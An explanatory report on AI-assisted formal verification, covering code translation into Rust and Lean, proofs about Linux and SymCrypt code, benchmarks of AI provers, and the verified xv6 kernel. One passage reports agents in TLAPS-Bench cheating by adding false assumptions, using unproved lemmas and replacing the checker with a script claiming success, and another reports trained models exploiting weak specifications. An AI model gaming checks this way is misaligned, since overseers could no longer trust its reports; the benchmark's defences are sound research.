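Unlike a bounded check, a proof can establish that the two versions of `fill` agree for arrays of every length. It would show that the two arrays match before the first pass through the loop, and that if they match before a pass, they also match after it. The main obstacle has been labour, because people had to define equivalence for each program and then write the proof.

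In February 2026, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* showed a way to avoid defining equivalence separately for each translation. The project defined it once for all translations from Rocq (formerly Coq) to Lean, both languages for writing programs and proofs, and a tool applied the definition to each piece of code. The code came from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and logic with 1,276 statements, including both definitions and theorems.

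For each statement, the tool reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. An AI agent writes the Lean version, and another program converts it back into Rocq so that both versions are in the same language. The agent then has to prove the theorem. A grader accepts the result only if the proof is valid, proves exactly the required theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions. If the grader rejects it, the agent can revise either the translation or the proof.

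The definition of equivalence took some care. Two data types A and B match if there are functions *to*, from A to B, and *from*, from B to A, that undo each other:

from(to(a)) = a and to(from(b)) = b.

A value a in A then matches a value b in B if to(a) = b. For example, a type for the days of the week matches another that lists the same seven days under different names. This test works for data but is too weak for theorems, because any two true statements match. A translator could replace "this compiler is correct" with "1 = 1". The developers therefore also require the translation of a statement to combine matching pieces in a matching way.

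The agents translated and proved 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and held up the rest. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the remaining 33. The agents did much better when they worked on one statement at a time and built on those they had already proved. No model succeeded with more than nine dependent statements at once.

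Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years of work, which gives its reported speed-up of more than 350 times. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the work of building the tool, which others can now reuse. The proofs are also very long, at roughly 36 lines for each line of the original. About 6,000 lines of Rocq became 25,000 lines of Lean with 215,000 lines of proof. This length matters less when a model writes the proofs and a computer checks them.

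Textbook material is much easier than systems code. Most of the statements are short, and problems rated hard or extreme predominated only among statements that added 17 or more lines. The textbook was probably in the models' training data too, though the equivalence proofs were new. The languages help even more, because functions in Rocq and Lean always finish and give the same result for the same input. They also have no pointers, no shared memory that another thread can change, and no undefined behaviour.

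Doing the same for C and Rust would first require precise mathematical models of both languages, and Rust's own list of undefined behaviour is still incomplete. The general definition of equivalence would also have to allow the translation to panic where the C program would overflow a buffer, without allowing arbitrary panics. Files, networks and threads would need models as well. A project could still start with small, self-contained parts such as image decoders, where the right result is easy to state.

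## How is translated code then proved free of a class of bugs?

Proving a single property of a Rust program, such as that it never panics, is much easier than proving that the program behaves like its C original, because only the second proof needs a mathematical model of C.

### Why safe Rust is easier to reason about

This C function moves all the money in one account to another:

```c
void move_all(unsigned *from, unsigned *to) {
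    *to += *from;
    *from = 0;
}
```

Suppose a C function takes the addresses of two accounts and moves the whole balance of the first into the second. If the accounts hold 3 and 5, they end up with 0 and 8. A programmer can't prove that the total never changes, because a caller can pass the same address twice, and an account holding 5 would then go to 10 and after that to 0. Every proof about C code has to deal with the possibility that two pointers refer to the same memory. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among the reasons why verifying code has been orders of magnitude harder than writing it.

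In Rust, both parameters would be mutable references, and the compiler rejects a call that borrows the same account twice. Unless the sum is too large for its type, the function therefore does nothing except turn two old values into two new ones:

(from, to) → (0, from + to)

This is an ordinary mathematical function with no memory or pointers. The total stays the same because 0 + (from + to) = from + to.

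### From Rust to Lean

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how to produce such functions from Rust code automatically. A tool called Charon runs the Rust compiler part of the way and saves the compiler's simplified internal version of the program. A second tool, Aeneas, translates that version into Lean functions. A person or an AI system then states a theorem about the functions and writes a proof, which Lean's proof checker accepts or rejects.

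Each Lean function has three possible results: *ok* with a value, *fail* for a panic, and *div* for a run that never ends. The Lean version of `move_all` returns *ok* when the sum fits in 32 bits and *fail* when it doesn't. Release builds of Rust normally let such a sum wrap round without a panic, so a proof that *fail* never occurs also rules out silent wraparound. A Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes the old array and returns a new one.

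Hax is an alternative that starts from an earlier stage of compilation and uses annotations in the Rust code. It can translate Rust into Lean or the languages of two other proof assistants, though its Lean output is still under development. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found that Hax changes the meaning of some Rust patterns. A proof about a wrongly translated function doesn't establish anything about the original function, so these translators are part of the trusted base.

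Verus, Creusot and Kani verify Rust code directly. With Verus and Creusot, programmers write specifications next to the code, and automatic provers handle the routine parts of the proof. Gordon (2025) used Verus to verify a key property of an existing bootloader, the program that starts a computer. Kani treats a function's inputs as unknowns, as symbolic equivalence checking does. It needs few annotations, but by default it checks loops only up to a set number of iterations, and the proof fails if a loop could run for more.

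How a translator writes its Rust affects what anyone can prove about it later. Aeneas doesn't support raw pointers, concurrency, or types such as `RefCell` that let several parts of a program change the same value, so it can't handle most of C2Rust's output. A linked list that keeps its nodes in an array and links them by position suits Aeneas much better than one built from `Rc` and `RefCell`.

### A Linux parser with two similar vulnerabilities

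When someone plugs in a webcam, it sends the computer short records of its video formats and frame sizes, called descriptors. Linux has to treat them as hostile input because any USB device can pretend to be a webcam. The parser for these descriptors had a buffer overflow in 2008, CVE-2008-3496, and an out-of-bounds write in 2024, CVE-2024-53104. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025) reports that Serbian authorities probably exploited the second bug when they unlocked a student activist's phone with equipment from the company Cellebrite. The equipment imitated a webcam, among other devices.

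The parser goes through the descriptors twice. On the first pass it counts the frame descriptors and reserves memory for them, and on the second it writes a record for each frame. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53104* explains that the second pass also accepted frames of an undefined type, which the first pass had not counted.

Suppose a malicious device lists three ordinary frames and two undefined ones, and each record takes 40 bytes. The kernel reserves 3 × 40 = 120 bytes but writes 5 × 40 = 200, so the last 80 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The fix, by Sevens, a Google researcher, adds one condition that makes the second pass skip formats that shouldn't have frames. The parser then writes three records into room for three. To exclude this flaw, the parser must satisfy

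frames written ≤ frames counted

for every possible set of descriptors.

*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how Runtime Verification used this parser to test a complete route from C to proved Rust, with language models helping at every step. The team first copied the parsing code out of the kernel unchanged and replaced only its surroundings. They kept both passes and the exact memory allocation because the 2024 flaw couldn't have occurred in a simpler version with one oversized buffer. That version would have been easier to verify, but proving the flaw absent from it would have been pointless.

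The team then wrote a safe Rust version and compared the two with a differential fuzzer. After they fixed one translation mistake, 54,019 runs produced no difference and covered 93% of the edges, the possible jumps from one piece of code to the next. The coverage is good, but the number of runs is small. If the fuzzer chose values at random, it would have had roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of finding a difference that depended on one particular 32-bit value. To check their set-up, the team also put the 2024 flaw back into both versions. The C version wrote outside its buffer, and the Rust version panicked.

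### A wrong number in both versions

One mismatch during fuzzing led to a real bug. The parser calculates the size of a video frame in bytes as

bits per pixel × width × height ÷ 8,

using 32-bit arithmetic for the product. The kernel's compiler settings make an overflow wrap round, but the team had compiled their copy of the C without that setting. Once they corrected this, the two versions agreed, but on a number that could be wrong. With 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps to 0. The parser records a frame size of zero when the right answer is 512 MiB.

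This defect doesn't break memory safety, because the code that copies video data uses the size of the memory actually allocated. But a size of zero makes a later step fail, which can crash a kernel configured to treat warnings as fatal. Someone else had reported the problem ten days earlier. Klaus reviewed that person's patch and found that the size could still reach zero in one way, so a contributor to the driver asked her to submit a three-part fix.

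Differential fuzzing would miss this mistake in the finished Rust version because both programs give the same wrong number, and a proof of memory safety would miss it because neither program uses that number to access memory it shouldn't.

### What the team has proved

The team has proved in Lean that the Rust parser never causes undefined behaviour on any input. This adds little to what the Rust compiler already guarantees, because a translated function can only result in *ok*, *fail* or *div*.

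The more useful theorem is that the first pass never counts fewer frames than the second pass writes. In safe Rust, a wrong count could cause only a panic, but a panic in the kernel can still crash the whole machine. The theorem rules out panics from an undercount for all inputs, including combinations of descriptors that the fuzzer never tried.

The team hasn't yet proved that the parser never panics on well-formed input. The proof must relate the parser's position in the bytes to the structure of the descriptors, which the team has reduced to four unproved lemmas (intermediate statements). The team has proved that five of the parser's 11 loops always finish. Runtime Verification's *Posts by Natalie Klaus*, which runs to 21 October, doesn't announce a complete proof. The team's fix for the frame size also went to the C driver. Linux still uses that driver, so the Rust parser is a demonstration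 for now.

AI provers wrote some of the proofs, and one prover, Aleph, also showed that a lemma was false. The lemma, about the running count of frames, looked obviously true, but it didn't limit the count's starting value. If the count is already the largest number its type can hold, adding one more frame overflows. Valid descriptors can't produce such a count, so the team added a limit to the lemma. A counterexample like this is useful because people often can't tell from a failed proof attempt whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

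### Verified cryptography at Microsoft

Microsoft is applying the same tools to code it ships. It is gradually moving SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, from C to Rust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reported in July 2026 that preview builds of Windows already used verified Rust code for SHA-3 (a family of hash functions) and ML-KEM (a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers).

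By September, Ho and colleagues had proved that 16,680 lines of Rust code are memory-safe, never panic and match the published standards. SHA-3 and ML-KEM account for 4,090 of those lines, and much of the rest is experimental code that Microsoft doesn't distribute. The Lean development is 237,160 lines long, but people don't have to read most of it. The part that restates the standards and sets out the assumed behaviour of special processor instructions is 2,827 lines long. For ML-KEM, it is 308 lines. Reviewers can compare these lines with the official text, and the team also runs them on official test data. Reviewers must also check the main theorems, but Lean checks the proofs, most of which AI agents wrote.

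Verification exposed a translation mistake in the Rust code for SHA-3. The code stores its output in blocks of eight bytes. If a program requests 3 bytes and then 20 more, the second request starts in the middle of a block. The Rust code correctly wrote the five bytes left in that block, but then wrote the next eight over them instead of after them, which left a gap further on. The mistake couldn't affect programs that requested all their output at once. The agent couldn't complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had found the same bug independently by differential testing.

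Another bug was in FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. One of its functions compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if not. It first combines all the differences into one number *d*, which is 0 for equal lists. Then it subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest 8. If *d* is 65,535, this gives

65,534 ÷ 256 = 255, ignoring the remainder,

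so the function treats two different lists as equal. A shift of 16 bits gives 0, as it should. The mistake could make the program return a value that depends on a secret after a security check had failed. It breaks no memory rule, so translation into safe Rust would have preserved it.

The team also had to prove that the code always finishes. ML-KEM fills a list with random numbers below 3,329 by drawing 12-bit numbers from a hash function and discarding the roughly 19% that are too large. Nothing obvious stops it from discarding numbers forever. But the hash function repeatedly scrambles its internal state with a reversible step, so the state must eventually return to its starting value. That starting state contains many zeros, which are acceptable numbers, so enough repetitions of the cycle would always fill the list. The cycle is extremely long, but it only has to be finite for the proof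 to work. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in less than an hour, following an argument that two cryptographers had already published.

Proved code can also be fast. The Rust version of ML-KEM ran its two main operations 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as SymCrypt's C version, though the experimental Rust version of SHA-2 was up to 40% slower. The proofs don't cover the code that connects the Rust to C programs, or information leaks through running time, which Microsoft tests for separately.

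### Why unsafe blocks need their own proofs

Aeneas can ignore aliasing only because it assumes that the whole program obeys Rust's borrowing rules. An unsafe block can break those rules, for example by creating two mutable references to the same account and passing both to `move_all`. The compiler accepts the call, and the balance of 5 may become 0, just as in C. The proof that the total never changes is still valid in Lean, but it no longer applies to the program.

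Developers usually use a comment to state what an unsafe block relies on, and the compiler doesn't check it. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how Runtime Verification turned such comments into formal statements for Binder, the part of Android that carries messages between apps and system services. Binder's Rust driver uses a union, a piece of memory that a program can read as several types. Aeneas doesn't support unions, so the team replaced it with a plain array of 40 bytes and had the compiler check that every field was in the same place as in the real kernel. They then proved that the code that reads this data never panics, whatever bytes an app sends. The proof applies to the modified version and relies on one assumption about data sizes.

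A more general solution is to give each unsafe function a contract that states what its callers must guarantee and what the function then does. For instance, ENCRUST's wrapper for `fill` uses a function from Rust's standard library that takes an address and a length and returns a slice. The address must be valid for that many elements, and no other code may use the memory while the slice exists. A verifier can prove that a Rust caller meets these conditions. If the caller is an untranslated C function, someone has to verify the C as well or trust it.

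Almost every Rust program depends on the standard library, so a mistake in its unsafe code could undermine proofs about many programs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes an open effort that began in November 2024 and pays contributors for solving verification challenges. Of the library's 33,955 functions, about 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe to call but contain unsafe code.

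Contributors wrote 725 Kani proofs by hand in the first 16 months, but progress levelled off around October 2025, before that period ended. The project therefore built a tool that generates a proof attempt for each function it can handle, and 11,970 of its 16,748 attempts succeeded. Only 806 of the successes are for unsafe functions, and 622 of those have no contract. Some of these 622 may be harmless for any input, but others may have passed only because Kani doesn't check the rule they could break, such as one of Rust's aliasing rules. Counting the handwritten proofs, Kani has checked 989 functions against formal contracts, about 3% of the library.

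The tool skipped 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they are generic, meaning they work with many types of data. Kani needs a specific type to generate inputs, and a proof for lists of numbers may not hold for lists of text.

The library's doubly linked list, which uses raw pointers, needs a different kind of proof. Contributors verified 19 of its functions with VeriFast, which can reason about lists of any length. VeriFast uses separation logic, in which a statement can describe several pieces of memory and require that they don't overlap. For example, to add a node at the front, the caller must supply a node that is separate from the list. The function then returns a list one node longer, with all its nodes still separate, which also rules out accidental loops. VeriFast doesn't yet check all of Rust's aliasing rules either.

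The project has found no new memory-safety vulnerability in the standard library. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that the library's existing tests work well, although the proofs leave out many of the hardest functions. By March 2026, nobody had submitted an acceptable solution to either of the two challenges on concurrency. This gap matters because concurrency bugs occur in real Rust code. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* describes a race condition in Binder's unsafe code that can corrupt the pointers in a linked list and crash the system. Runtime Verification's proof about Binder covers only the code that reads incoming objects, so it wouldn't have caught this flaw.

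## How well do AI agents write machine-checked proofs?

AI agents wrote most of the proofs for Microsoft's SymCrypt. In tests on other software, published since September 2025, the best agents now rarely fail when people supply the statement to prove and the task is a single function or lemma. They still fail often on whole repositories and on designs for distributed systems, where they have to find the intermediate statements themselves. The specifications they write are often incomplete.

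### Attempts and checks

Most of these agents work in a loop. The agent writes some code, an annotation or a few proof steps and runs the checker. If the checker rejects the work, it reports what failed, and the agent revises the work and runs the checker again.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. At the last step, the agent needs Q but cites the assumption P. The checker stops there and returns the line number, an error message and the statement that still needs a proof. The agent can then cite the right assumption.

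*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean tasks. The system solved 176 tasks when the checker gave full error reports, but only 110 when the checker answered "accepted" or "rejected".

Language models often write convincing arguments that are wrong. A sound checker rejects these, so a bad attempt wastes time and money but can't get a false theorem accepted. One lemma in Kan and colleagues' study was proved after 28 failed attempts, but the final proof is as reliable as one that worked the first time.

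An agent can still cheat by changing what it has to prove or by tampering with the checker. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) caught agents cheating in three ways. One agent added a false assumption, from which anything follows. Another relied on a helper lemma without proving it. A third replaced the checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". The researchers therefore keep the theorem in a file the agent can't edit, reject new assumptions, require a proof of every lemma, and run the final check on a clean machine.

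### Solvers and proof assistants

Verification tools fall into two families. In one, which includes Dafny, Verus and SPARK, the author writes contracts (preconditions and postconditions) and loop invariants next to the code. The tool turns them into proof obligations and passes these to an automatic solver. Dafny uses the solver Z3 (*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, 2026).

This Dafny method finds the largest element of an array:

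```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, that the array isn't empty. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, that no element is larger than m. The code is correct, but Dafny rejects it. Dafny can't follow the loop pass by pass, because the array can be any length. After the loop, it assumes only that the loop has ended and that any invariants hold. This loop has no invariants, so under those assumptions m could be any number, and the solver can't prove the postcondition.

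Two lines between the `while` line and the opening brace repair this:

```dafny
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
```

The second invariant says that none of the first i elements is larger than m. The solver now has to prove three simple things about it:

- Before the first pass, i is 1 and m is a[0], so the invariant says only that a[0] ≤ a[0].
- During a pass, m becomes the larger of its old value and a[i]. If none of the first i elements was larger than the old m, none of the first i + 1 is larger than the new one.
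- When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the invariant covers every element. This is the postcondition.

In the other family of tools (Lean, Rocq and Isabelle), the author writes the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. A Lean proof about the same loop might use induction on the number of elements, split into cases depending on whether the new element is larger than m, and prove the inequality in each case. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but the author decides the structure of the proof.

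Tan (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. When a solver gives up on a true statement, the person writing the proof has to guess which extra hint would help. Dafny also relies on the solver being correct, whereas Lean and Rocq rely on a small proof checker.

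### Single functions

The largest early test, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), covered both families. It gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proof, which the researchers call vericoding. The test had more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages, most of them solvable in under 100 lines. The models had five attempts at nearly every task.

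| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny's solver proves many of the routine steps automatically. Verus has a solver too, but its proofs must also rule out overflow in Rust's fixed-size numbers. The researchers think that models did badly in Lean mainly because most of their Lean training was in mathematics. The scores are slightly too high, because in a sample of successful answers, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

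Agents have improved a great deal since then. In the 2025 test, the nine models together solved 25.4% of the VERINA tasks in Lean. Eight months later, Agarwal and colleagues' system solved 176 tasks, or 93%. Newer models explain only part of the gain, because this system could also use tools and make many more attempts.

AI systems have also solved nearly everything in other collections of small tasks. The same system solved 149 of the 150 tasks in Verus-Bench. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that another system, VeriStruct, verified 128 of 129 functions in a set of Rust data structures. In a harder test of 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, the best agent solved over 80%.

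### A whole library, one lemma at a time

Kan and colleagues tested an AI agent on much harder proofs, from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Iris uses separation logic, as do the VeriFast proofs of Rust's linked list. Proving a single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days. The researchers deleted the proofs from Iris's four core modules but kept the statements, definitions and surrounding code. They then gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7 without internet access, up to 30 attempts to prove each lemma.

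The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt. This took about 16 days of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma on average. Earlier learning-based systems for Rocq had proved between 12% and 48% of their test theorems, most of which were easier. The agent also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

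It also proved 217 lemmas from RustBelt, a Rocq project that verifies Rust types, including those for sharing data between threads. RustBelt doesn't solve the Rust standard library project's two concurrency challenges, because its proofs are about a simplified model of Rust. But the result suggests that writing such proofs is no longer the main obstacle.

Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs during training. Kan and colleagues found that the model's proofs differed from the originals, except in trivial one-line cases. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from Rocq to Lean, and it proved all of them in under two hours. These results make simple recall unlikely, though the model could still have learned the ideas from the Rocq versions.

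A more serious limitation is that people had already divided the theory into thousands of lemmas and put them in a workable order. Smaller steps make the proofs easier. The Lean version is split into 72 lemmas and the Rocq version into 49, and the agent proved 90% of the Lean lemmas and 76% of the Rocq ones on its first attempt. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 proved 40 short lemmas but often failed when a proof ran past about 50 lines.

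### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to plan the lemmas themselves. It consists of 43 Lean repositories based on real projects, such as Python libraries, distributed systems and blockchain protocols. People wrote its 2,705 specifications. The agent has 90 minutes to write the code for a repository and prove that it meets all the specifications for that repository.

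GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43 repositories at its highest reasoning setting but only two at its default setting. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and Claude Sonnet 5 completed two. Both were still writing proofs when the time ran out, so a longer limit would probably have helped them. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent, even in a second version of the test that supplied the code.

At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. An average repository has about 63. If failures were spread at random, the chance of completing one would be

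0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. GPT-5.5 completed well over half, so its failures must be concentrated in a minority of repositories. In nine of the 16 it didn't finish, more than ten specifications were still unproved.

Specifications fail together because they depend on the same missing facts. For example, one Vero repository is a bank ledger with a specification that new accounts start with a balance of zero. Proving it would require a lemma that looking up an account immediately after adding it returns the stored value. Other ledger specifications are likely to need the same lemma. Helper lemmas make up about three quarters of the proof text in the completed repositories, and nearly every one of those repositories uses some of them for several specifications.

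The hardest specifications need a chain of helper lemmas. Ye and colleagues measured the length of each chain in one GPT-5.5 run, then checked how many of the same specifications the other runs proved. When the agents wrote their own code, they proved 84% of the specifications that had needed no helper lemma but only 51% of those that had needed a chain of four or more.

Agents that write their own code can choose code that is easier to prove correct. In five cases they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications, while the same agents proved 201 with the original algorithms. But this was unusual. Agents mostly settled on their code in the first half of the session, and when a proof got stuck they kept working on the proof instead of changing the code.

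### Proving during design

Agarwal and colleagues built their system, Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS), to avoid this habit. They tested it on key-value stores, databases that keep each value under a name and hold copies on several servers. Seven specifications each describe what clients may see while changes spread between the servers. One, read-your-writes, requires that a client who changes a value and then reads it see the change, even if a different server answers. The proof must cover every order in which messages can arrive.

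IDS develops the code and the proof at the same time. It writes part of a design, marks the gaps, and has Rocq check that everything so far fits together. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a counter. The agent decides to store the count as the length of a list, proves that a new counter reads zero, and leaves the function that adds one for later. Rocq accepts the file despite the gap. If the agent gets stuck on a proof, another agent suggests helper lemmas or starts again with a different design.

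Changing the design let IDS finish the proof for the hardest published specification. IDS first kept all of a server's data in one object, so each proof had to cover every key and message at once. When the proof stalled, IDS gave each key its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per key. IDS finished in 10 hours for $148, while experts had needed nine to 12 months for the original proof.

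IDS met all seven specifications, at an average of 6.8 hours and $106 each. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 each met two, with the same instructions and budget. IDS runs mainly on Codex, so its advantage comes from how it organises the work. When the researchers required IDS to finish the code before starting the proof, it reliably met only one of the seven. The same rule had a much smaller effect on VERINA's small functions, cutting the number solved from 176 to 160.

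All seven tests concern the same kind of program, and the researchers helped write six of the specifications. The specifications omit some features a commercial database needs, such as the ability to add servers while it runs.

### Finding the invariant

In TLAPS-Bench, the design is fixed, and the agent has to find the invariants that make a proof possible. The designs are written in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. One design describes how servers elect a leader in Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. The agent must prove that no two servers ever lead in the same term, or election round.

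Each term has at most one leader, but this can't be proved just by showing that each step preserves the property. A state could have one leader and a second candidate that also has a majority of the votes for that term. The property holds in that state, but the next step can make the candidate a leader too. The real system never reaches such a state, and the proof has to show why.

The agent therefore needs a stronger invariant: every leader has votes from a majority, and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. With five servers, two leaders in the same term would need at least 3 + 3 = 6 votes, so some server would have voted twice. Agents can test a proposed invariant with a model checker, a tool that searches a limited set of states for counterexamples. This can quickly show that an invariant is wrong, but only a proof covers all states.

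OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model tested, proved 31 of 70 properties (44.3%) from 12 real designs. Cheng and colleagues also used agents to complete proofs nobody had done before, including several for the logs that databases write before changing their data. These proofs are about designs, so a programmer could still make mistakes when turning a design into code.

The 44.3% figure dates from November 2026, within weeks of an internal Anthropic model settling the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a proof that passed computer proof checkers (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026). Software lags partly because its proofs depend on long chains of definitions specific to one project, whereas mathematicians using Lean build on a large shared library (*VeriSoftBench*, 2026). The models and budgets also differ, so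 the gap may partly reflect how much effort developers have spent on each field.

### When the agent writes the specification

People wrote or approved the specifications in most of these tests. Even a short specification can be wrong, like the one for the `Largest` method above. Its postcondition requires only that no element is larger than m. A program that adds up the elements and ignores their minus signs would also satisfy it. For the array −5, −2 it returns 7, which isn't in the array. The specification also has to require that m is one of the elements.

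Agents learn to exploit weak specifications. Tan trained open-weight models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the accepted programs satisfied weak specifications without doing the intended job. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the rate from 9.7% to only 31.1%.

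Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, had agents write the specifications too. Each agent got a Python program and had to produce a Lean version of it, theorems about what it should do, and proofs of those theorems. The score combines three fractions: how many files Lean accepts, how many of the agent's theorems have complete proofs, and how well the theorems match a reference set. For Codex with GPT-5.4 this gives

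(1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22. Lean accepted every file from both agents, but most of their theorems did not match the reference theorems. The matching score is a rough estimate because another language model assigns it and may mark down a useful theorem that is missing from the reference set. Only about 57% of the theorems in the reference files have complete proofs.

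*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured the practical value of a good specification. The researchers gave 500 real problem reports from Python projects to Claude Opus 4.8. One report was about a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification for that problem requires the plot's boundaries to contain every point and each boundary to touch a point, the same two-part condition that `Largest` needs.

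The model resolved 85.0% of the problems without a specification and 95.1% with a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit. Most of those that failed specified only part of the required behaviour.

The 95.1% is probably higher than a developer could expect in practice, because Ma and colleagues' agents saw the correct fix when they wrote the specifications. They checked that the specifications didn't reveal the fix, but a developer with a new bug has no correct fix to work from.

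## How large a system can be verified, and what stands in the way?

Before AI agents could write proofs, verifying a few thousand lines of C took a team several years. The developers of the seL4 kernel, for example, completed its main proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work. They wrote 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the assembly code and start-up code, and assumed that the C compiler worked correctly.

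CompCert, a C compiler from the same period, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source prescribes. This took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). According to CompCert's website, the compiler qualified in March 2026 for critical avionics software on ATR's regional aircraft.

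The developers of both systems wrote their code with the proof in mind, unlike the developers of most existing software. For instance, seL4 ran on a single processor core and checked for interrupts at only a few points, which left far fewer cases to prove.

### A teaching kernel, proved down to its bytes

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. It runs on several processor cores at once and has processes, pipes and a file system that survives power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified its kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, with Claude Code agents. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. Even if both of them did nothing else, that is little more than half a person-year.

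Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept the kernel in C. Apart from fixing bugs, they changed little, mainly some debugging features that deliberately ignored locks. An ordinary compiler turns the C source into 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof covers those instructions as bytes in memory, running on a mathematical model of a whole computer with eight cores, a disk and a console. Nobody therefore has to trust the compiler or use a verified one such as CompCert, and the method needs no mathematical model of C.

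The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can reply only with `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers `cat`, `grep` and some other commands, combinations of them, and files that persist across a reboot. The 1.6-million-line proof has to rule out every buffer overflow and use after free in the kernel, because any of them could change what the console prints, and it has to do so for every order in which the cores and devices might act.

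The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. It also doesn't rule out information leaks, so one process might still be able to learn another's secrets.

### Proving a concurrent system piece by piece

Suppose two cores each add one to a shared counter that holds 5. Each core reads the counter, adds one and writes the result. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one of the additions is lost. With three steps per core, the steps of two cores can interleave in 20 orders, and those of eight cores in about 3.7 × 10¹⁷. That is too many to check one by one in a proof, and a real kernel takes far more than three steps.

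Separation logic treats the right to use memory as something that code can own, hand over and get back. The statement

counter ↦ 5

means that the counter holds 5, and also that whoever owns the statement is the only one who may read or write the counter. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compare this to a mutable reference in Rust. The difference is that somebody has to prove ownership here, whereas Rust's compiler checks it automatically.

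A lock that only one core can hold at a time protects the counter. While the lock is free, the statement about the counter belongs to the lock. A core that takes the lock also takes the statement, and must give it back when it releases the lock. Until then, the proof can treat that core's three steps as if nothing else were running, because no other core, interrupt or device may access the counter.

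A function's specification mentions only the memory and registers that the function uses. Anything else its caller owns is unchanged. Each function in xv6 can therefore have its own specification and proof, in separate files, and many agents can work on them at the same time. A general theorem combines the proofs into a result about the whole machine.

### What the proof uncovered

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in `grep`. It also exposed a mistake in the official RISC-V model and another in a tool that translates this model into Lean.

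A bug in the xv6 kernel shows how ownership reveals mistakes. Each process record has its own lock, but a different lock protects the field that identifies the parent process. The function `freeproc` changed this field while holding only the record's own lock. The proof could not proceed past that line because the right to change the field belonged to the other lock.

Another bug was that the xv6 kernel lacked the instruction that clears a RISC-V core's instruction cache. After the kernel loaded a new program into memory, the core could run old instructions cached from the same addresses. The bug was hard to find by testing because xv6's developers had used only QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware but doesn't show this behaviour.

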